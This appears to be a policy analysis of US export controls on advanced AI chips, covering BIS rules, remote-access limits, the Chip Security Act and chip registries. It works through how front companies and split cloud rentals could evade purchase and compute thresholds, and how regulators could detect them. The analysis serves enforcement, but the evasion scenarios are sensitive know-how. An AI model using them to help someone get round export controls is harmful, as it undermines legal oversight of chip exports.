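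Under the H200 rule, a Chinese company can get a case-by-case review for H200s sent to China. Oddly, the test means BIS still starts from a presumption of refusal for H200s sent to the company's subsidiary in Singapore, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out.

A parent-company test stops subsidiaries but not front companies. If a local businessman owns the front company, the test correctly identifies the owner but misses the Chinese customer behind the order.

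### Renting instead of buying

A Chinese company could also rent computing power from someone else's data centre abroad. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that its rules did not cover providing this service, because the provider doesn't ship anything to the customer.

Since 19 November 2026, a supplier has needed a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million TPP, about 750 H100s. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the aim as preventing buyers from using remote computing to get round the limits on physical shipments.

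National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the total can cover several "linked data centers" if they share computing resources or workloads. This addresses the most valuable kind of splitting, which is training one large model across several sites, because the company has to connect the sites and BIS adds them together when it does.

A company with many small jobs could avoid the threshold more easily by renting 700 chips from each of five unconnected data centres, for 3,500 in all. Each operator would see a customer below the threshold, as the two chemical distributors did.

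TPP measures speed, so the threshold depends on how many chips a customer can use at once, not how long it uses them. Renting 800 H100s for a week would exceed the threshold, but renting 700 for a year would not, even though it would provide more than forty times as much computing.

The duty continues after the sale, so a data centre operator that starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold with chips it already has must get authorisation. The Vanguard USA reports that operators who were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, are exempt.

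BIS maintains that the 2023 rule already prohibited these rentals, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice. BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which it would hardly have needed if it already had that authority. Companies that relied on the advice have good reason to worry about past contracts.

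The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American-headquartered company that meets the conditions. This licence requirement may matter more for smuggling than the limit on rentals. It applies to orders of any size, so a front company in Singapore can't avoid it by ordering 50 chips instead of 5,000. BIS should also see orders to every manufacturer before the chips ship, and could add them up. Its officials would still have to recognise that several applicants were working for the same customer.

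### What BIS expects of sellers

Many of these duties depend on what the seller knows. BIS treats awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it, so a seller can't protect itself by avoiding awkward questions. The seller also has to resolve any red flag, BIS's term for something about an order that looks wrong, before going ahead.

BIS guidance issued in May 2025 lists warning signs for AI chips, including a customer that entered the business only after the October 2022 controls and a data centre that can't show it has the power and cooling for the chips it has ordered. Under the November 2026 rule, suppliers should also keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its own customers, including whether Chinese companies directly or indirectly own or control them. It is also a red flag if the data centre can't or won't provide enough information.

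Sellers can't rely on a buyer's signed promise alone. According to Morgan Lewis, recent enforcement cases show that such promises don't outweigh other evidence that the buyer is lying. BIS therefore expects more of sellers now than it would have under the low-volume exception, which relied on the buyer's certificate.

These checks would help against a large front company such as Company-1, the alleged front in the Super Micro case, but they are weaker against a split order. A new company that buys 300 chips and rents a suitable room shows only one of the warning signs, its age, and plenty of honest AI companies are just as new. To find the split, the seller would have to compare its customers, but each warning sign concerns only one customer at a time.

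In November 2026, Nvidia told data-centre operators that at least 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. Because Nvidia's limit is a percentage, larger operators can do more business with Chinese companies. If "business" means chips in use, an operator with 100,000 chips could rent 49,000 of them to Chinese companies, about 65 times the amount at which BIS requires a licence.

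### The Chip Security Act is not law

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports. The committee voted 42 to 0 and sent the bill to the full House, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Some accounts wrongly say that Congress approved the bill that month.

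Lawmakers have since tried to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes. On 1 December 2026 they were still negotiating the wording, in talks that also covered the AI OVERWATCH Act. According to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026), the version of that act that the committee approved in January, by 42 votes to two, would set two limits on chip power. Exports above the lower limit would need a licence, and sales to countries of concern above the higher limit would stop.

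Unlike the rules that count purchases, the Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have some means of showing whether they have been diverted. The Commerce Department could choose among methods such as inspections, company attestations and location signals, in which a chip answers a message and the delay shows roughly how far away it is. The committee's version wouldn't require tracking technology or a remote off switch.

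Location signals would be the most useful method against split purchases. If eight front companies each sent 300 chips to China, the signals would show that all 2,400 were there, and nobody would need to work out who owned the companies. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for confirmation. Nvidia has since announced that it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are, which makes Foster's account easier to believe.

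Inspections would be easier to defeat. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's text calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice. Rehman has no legal background, but the objection is sound. With enough warning, a company can fill a warehouse with dummy servers, as the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly did.

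A separate bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, would pay people to report such schemes. The Senate passed it in May 2026 and sent it to the House. Whistleblowers would receive 10 to 30 percent of the fines their information led to, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. A warehouse worker whose tip led to a $100 million fine could collect at least $10 million. An insider may be the only person who knows that several small buyers are working for one customer.

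## An aggregation rule for AI chip buyers, worked through

Suppose a government wanted to catch front companies that buy AI chips for one hidden customer. It might start by requiring sellers to report any buyer that receives 1,000 or more restricted chips in a calendar year. No such rule is in force, and the closest equivalent, the yearly allowance in the AI Diffusion Rule, was never applied.

A Chinese company wants to buy 20,000 H100s without appearing in a report. *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023) assumes a typical price of $35,000 per chip, so the purchase would cost $700 million. Twenty front companies can buy 999 chips each, or 19,980 in all, and a twenty-first can buy the last 20. No company reaches the 1,000-chip threshold, so no seller files a report.

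### What to add up

An official could add up the purchases by something other than company name, but only if somebody has recorded sales below the threshold. From here on, we assume that sellers record every sale and that an official looks more closely at any total of 1,000 chips or more.

The front companies have some things in common:

- Three have the same registered owner, while each of the others has a separate owner on paper.
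- One trading firm pays for eight of them.
- Four data centres in four countries each take delivery for five companies.
- One freight forwarder, a firm that arranges transport, handles the chips of twelve.

The company that buys only 20 chips shares nothing with the rest.

| Purchases added up by | Largest total | Chips in totals of 1,000 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Company, calendar year | 999 | None |
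| Company, any 12 months | 999 | None |
| Registered owner | 2,997 | 2,997 |
| Payer | 7,992 | 7,992 |
| Freight forwarder | 11,988 | 11,988 |
| Delivery address | 4,995 | 19,980 |

The delivery address works best here, although a buyer who knew the rule could use 20 data centres instead of four. But new addresses are harder to get than new company names. A company's 999 chips fill about 125 servers, which together weigh about 15 tonnes and need a lot of power and cooling. In 2023 Grunewald and Aird found at least 59 data centres in Indonesia, 24 in Thailand and 19 in Vietnam that rented out space, and not all of them could house a large cluster.

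Adding up purchases by registered owner finds only three of the companies. Adding them up by beneficial owner, the person or company in control, would give a total of 20,000, but the official is still trying to find out who that owner is.

No purchases in this example exceed the rolling-window limit, but without it the buyer could use each company's allowance in both December and January and would need only 11 companies.

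Each way of adding up also requires different data and catches some honest buyers.

| Added up by | Data needed | Who has the data | Lawful buyers flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficial owner | Who controls each company | Company registers and banks, where the law requires disclosure | Cloud companies with the same main investor |
| Payer | The account that sent the money | The seller and the banks | Customers of a lender that finances chips |
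| Delivery address | Where the chips will run | The seller, the forwarder and the data centre | Start-ups that rent space in the same building |
| Freight forwarder | Shipping records | The forwarder and customs | Almost anyone who uses a large forwarder |
| Any 12 months | The date of each purchase | The seller | A company that buys 600 chips in November and 600 in March |

Twenty start-ups with 60 chips each in one rented hall would add up to 1,200 chips, so an official who grouped buyers by address alone would waste a lot of time on them. Looking for two or three links at once would help. Suppose any two of 300 honest small buyers have a 5 percent chance of sharing a data centre, a 10 percent chance of sharing a forwarder and a 1 percent chance of sharing a payer. Of the 44,850 possible pairs, about 2,240 would share a data centre, about 224 of those would also share a forwarder, and only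 about two would share all three.

Those percentages are invented, and the real overlap would be larger because companies in the same city tend to use the same forwarders. The official would still have a manageable list. Front companies could stay off it by sharing nothing, but then somebody would have to arrange 21 separate sources of money, buildings and shippers.

### The price of one more front company

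Anyone can set up a shell company online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, but investigators can take years to expose it, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a Center for a New American Security paper (Grunewald and Fist, 2025).

The cover story costs more. Grunewald and Aird assumed that smugglers would spend about $76,000 a year in each country on offices, legal fees and other running costs, and $32,000 on each worker. If each front company needed its own office and two workers, it would cost about $145,000 in its first year, including $5,000 to set it up. They based these rough figures mostly on intuition and on costs in Vietnam.

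Each company also needs $35 million to pay for its chips. Splitting the order adds little to the total capital the hidden buyer needs, but each of the 21 young companies would need a believable explanation for having that much money.

The $145,000 is about 0.4 percent of the value of the chips it helps to obtain. Even if a convincing front cost $1 million, the share would be under 3 percent. In the earlier pseudoephedrine example, the medicine each recruit bought was worth $21, and the maker paid the recruit $219 on top of the shop price, more than ten times the medicine's value.

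A government could raise the cost of splitting by lowering the threshold.

| Threshold, chips per year | Companies needed for 20,000 chips | Value of chips per company | Cost of a front as a share of that value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 21 | $35 million | 0.4% |
| 100 | 203 | $3.5 million | 4% |
| 10 | 2,223 | $315,000 | 46% |

Even with a threshold of ten chips, splitting purchases would cost chip buyers proportionally far less than it cost methamphetamine makers, and a university that bought two servers would be over the limit.

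A lower threshold might do more by increasing the number of people who know about the scheme. Suppose two people at each front company know the truth and each has a 1 percent chance of telling the authorities in a given year. The chance that at least one of them tells the authorities that year is 34 percent with 21 companies and 98 percent with 203.

Grunewald and Aird expected smugglers to move more chips through a few large fronts. They estimated that shell companies placing small orders could bring about 1,500 chips into China in 2025, and that fake cloud companies placing large orders could bring in 14,000. Their estimates of the scale were much too low if Epoch AI's median estimate of 280,000 smuggled chips for that year is roughly right, but they seem to have been right about which method would move more chips.

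A limit on purchases per name works poorly for both chips and cold tablets, because a false buyer costs little compared with the profit. But a methamphetamine maker soon uses up the tablets, while a chip has a serial number and stays useful for years, so a government can check on it after the sale.

### Who could do the adding

Suppose the hidden buyer uses five sellers, and each of the five companies at a data centre buys from a different one. A seller that added up its own sales by address, as an American chemical distributor adds up a customer's purchases over a month, would count only 999 chips going to each data centre.

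If the sellers used a shared log, as pharmacies do with NPLEx, the total at each address would be 4,995. Such a log should be easier to organise than it was for pharmacies, because there are few server makers. But it would also have to cover distributors, since chips often pass through several before reaching the user.

A government could require the same information from everyone and combine it with bank and customs records that sellers can't see. The DEA did something similar with import declarations in the Clifton case. In the example, each country's government would find one suspicious data centre on its territory. The US government could find all four if it received reports of resales abroad as well as exports.

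An international body could combine reports from all the countries involved, as the INCB does through PEN Online. It would be best placed to find a buyer who set up each company in a different country, but governments would first have to agree to create it, and China would have little reason to help.

Reports on the US side are the most realistic starting point, because American rules already cover the chips and most of the companies that design them are American. But BIS has too few people to read them. In 2025, one BIS officer was responsible for investigations, inspections and outreach in all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, according to Grunewald and Fist.

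### A register of chips

Grunewald and Aird proposed a chip registry in 2023 because BIS did not know where exported chips were or who was supposed to own them. Anyone who exported, re-exported or transferred advanced chips would give BIS their serial numbers and models, the end user, and the place where the chips would run. BIS could then inspect a data centre knowing which chips should be there.

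The registry would also allow random inspections. BIS would draw serial numbers from the list, and inspectors would visit the chips or ask the owners to post them in at short notice. If *N* chips are on the register, *m* of them are missing and inspectors check *n*, the chance of picking at least one missing chip is roughly:

1 − (1 − *m*/*N*)ⁿ

Grunewald and Aird wanted BIS to be 90 percent confident that nobody had smuggled 10,000 or more chips. They said BIS would need to sample 500 chips out of one million, or 4,600 out of ten million. The formula gives about half those numbers, so they may have allowed for inspections that fail to notice a missing chip.

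If all 20,000 chips in the example had gone to China and the register listed ten million, a sample of 4,600 would include about nine of them. That number would be the same whether one company or 21 had bought them, because BIS samples chips rather than companies. Once inspectors found that one company's chips were gone, they could look up who else had used its address, payer or forwarder.

Grunewald and Aird estimate that the registry and inspections would cost $10 million to $12 million a year, less than 2 percent of what the hidden buyer in the example spends on chips. The programme would depend on inspections at short notice and on inspectors who could recognise a real chip. Having a chip mailed in is probably a better test than reading labels in a warehouse, given the dummy servers in the Super Micro case.

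In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a similar directory, but to check that nobody trains a powerful AI model in breach of agreed rules. His directory would start at the factory. Fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make such chips in 2023, so he thought it might be fairly easy to count their output. Each holder would be responsible for the chips until the next one took over, and owners would report resales and damage. An international consortium would run the system, and inspectors would check chips at random.

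Tracking chips from the factory would also cover those that a front company buys inside the United States. Grunewald and Aird's registry would miss these purchases because it begins with the export. They suggested extending it to all sales but were unsure whether BIS had the authority.

Shavit would exempt individuals who bought only a small fraction of the chips. That would allow split purchases like those at pharmacies, since 2,500 people who each bought one eight-chip server could together supply all 20,000 chips.

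His proposal also includes a check on what the chips do. Each chip would occasionally save part of the model in its memory, and the owner would keep records of the training. In principle, this could show that chips belonging to 21 companies had all been used to train the same model.

Shavit also considered a company that reports one long training run as several short ones, each starting where the last one stopped. To prevent this, every run would have to begin from random values that inspectors could reproduce. He acknowledged that nobody yet had a reliable way to verify the training records, and that hundreds of thousands of chips already sold might lack the necessary security features.

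### The 2025 draft and its threshold

Grunewald and Fist later wrote a simpler version of the registry that they thought BIS could introduce with its existing budget and powers. Their draft regulation covers changes of location or ownership that involve a foreign place or company and more than 100 items over any three months. The previous owner would have to report these changes by the end of the following month.

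The report would give each item's serial number, its new owner and the site's operator. BIS could therefore total purchases by company and by site, but the draft doesn't require the names of the beneficial owner or the freight forwarder. The report would also include a purchase order, which may not show who is paying.

The draft is unclear about whether the 100-item limit applies to each buyer or to all of the seller's transfers. If it applies to each buyer, a front company could receive 100 items every three months without a report, and 50 such companies could obtain 20,000 chips a year. If a server with eight chips counts as one item, seven companies would be enough.

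If the limit applies to the seller's total, a large manufacturer would have to report every foreign sale, even one of five chips, so splitting an order among several buyers wouldn't avoid a report. This rule is much better, though it would produce more reports. Grunewald and Fist expect large sellers to automate them.

An earlier suggestion by Grunewald and Aird has a similar weakness. They proposed licences and stricter customer checks in countries where smugglers were likely to buy, but thought BIS could save work by applying both only to orders of more than 100 or 1,000 chips. That would give smugglers a reason to place smaller orders.

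Grunewald and Fist also recommended location checks, partly because smugglers can combine many small orders into one large cluster once the servers are in China. A smuggler could disconnect a chip to avoid these checks, so much depends on what happens when a chip stops responding. If the owner then had to produce the chip or explain its loss, disconnecting it would only draw attention.

### Secrecy, delay and resale

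Companies may not want a government, let alone their competitors, to know how many chips they buy and where they keep them. Grunewald and Aird reply that companies own almost all of these chips, so a registry would involve little monitoring of individuals, and that the US government already tracks some devices containing radioactive material. A shared log could also show a seller only whether to stop and check, without revealing anyone else's sales, which would address most of the worry about competitors. A central list of the world's most valuable computers would still attract thieves and spies, so whoever kept it would need good security.

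Reports filed after the sale wouldn't delay honest orders, but they might arrive too late. In the $120 million order described earlier, a broker helped the Chinese customer set up a Malaysian shell company with its own website and email address. He then rented space in a Malaysian data centre to house the chips in case Nvidia's staff came to look. Some weeks later, the chips left for China.

Suppose the 21 companies spread their purchases evenly over the year. The total at each of the four data centres would pass 1,000 chips in March, and on the draft's timetable BIS would have the March reports by the end of April. By then about 6,700 chips would have been sold, but BIS could still stop the other 13,300. If the companies bought everything in January, the reports would help only with the investigation. A reasonable compromise would be to require advance notice for a company's first order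 and let established customers report afterwards.

Chips also change hands legitimately, so a register soon becomes useless if nobody updates it. The best solution is to hold the last registered owner responsible for the chip. A reseller who failed to report a sale might later have to produce a chip it no longer had, which gives it a reason to keep the register accurate. This wouldn't worry a front company that planned to disappear, but it might worry the distributor that supplied it.

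A register would also make smuggled chips easier to trace. Grunewald and Fist found 132 advertisements for restricted chips on three Chinese websites, many with photographs, although some were probably fake. If BIS obtained one of the chips, it could use the serial number to find the last registered owner.

### Sellers outside American reach

A distributor abroad may not care about American reporting rules because, as Grunewald and Aird point out, a company has little reason to obey US export law if the United States can't punish it. Grunewald and Fist reply that BIS can blacklist the distributor and urge Nvidia to stop supplying it. They put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 80 to 95 percent, so that would be a serious threat.

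The reply is convincing as long as BIS finds out about the distributor and Nvidia cooperates. Grunewald and Fist themselves say that the current rules encourage companies to know as little as possible about who ends up with their chips. A reporting duty would help by making it harder for them to claim ignorance.

Purchases inside the United States need a different approach. In CyberScoop's *We’re only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg* (2026), Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, asks Congress to require closer checks on customers before the goods reach customs. He also says the federal government spent $122 million on enforcing export controls in 2025, about a twentieth of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case.

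An aggregation rule addresses smuggling, but it wouldn't settle the larger argument about whether export controls can achieve their purpose. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that export controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, and that smuggling is only one of the reasons.

### Splitting the work among cloud providers

The hidden buyer could also rent chips instead of buying them, which would keep it out of a register of owners. If it rented 750 H100s at each of 27 data centres, it would stay under the limit in the November 2026 remote-access rule unless somebody noticed that the data centres were working together.

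Researchers call this compute structuring, borrowing the term for splitting up bank deposits. They have mostly studied it under proposed rules for AI models trained with more than a certain amount of computing. A developer could avoid these rules by dividing the training among several cloud providers.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) would make each provider responsible for noticing when one customer poses as several. Providers probably do this already to stop customers from evading their terms of service. Finding a customer who uses several providers would require them to share information. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) agrees that a provider can fairly easily recognise a training run spread over its own data centres but has great difficulty when part of the work is elsewhere.

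Opinions differ on how serious this is. *Certified Safe* (2024) calls the wider challenge of detecting illegal training "shallow", because promising solutions exist. It suggests checking cloud customers' identities and requiring licences for training runs close to the threshold, so that nobody could train half a model on one cloud order and the rest on another. But the licensing requirement would have its own lower limit, and a developer could stay below it by splitting the work into smaller pieces.

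*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) expresses more concern, because splitting is becoming technically easier. Groups of chips in different places can train copies of the same model on different data and combine their results from time to time. The developers of INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet in 2024, combined results only once every 38 minutes. A provider might recognise the pattern from the amount of data and the addresses it goes to, but a developer could wait longer between exchanges to hide it.

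The size of the largest models limits this kind of evasion. *Governing Through the Cloud* notes that each new generation has generally needed about ten times as much computing as the last. If a model needs ten times the threshold, the developer has to use at least 11 providers to stay below it at each one. A model that needs 100 times the threshold would require at least 101. Few companies rent out computing on that scale, so the developer would soon run out of providers or have to split the work across several accounts with the same one, which is easier to detect.

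This argument is weaker for smaller models. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) using computers on different continents. The paper also cites Mueller, a sceptic who thinks governing AI through computing power would require total control over the world's networked computers, which he considers unrealistic at best.

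Mueller is probably right about anyone willing to train a modest model slowly on whatever computers are available. A company that wants the equivalent of 20,000 H100s has fewer choices, because it needs thousands of servers in buildings with enough electricity to run them. The paper warns that even this constraint could disappear within a decade if distributed training continues to improve.
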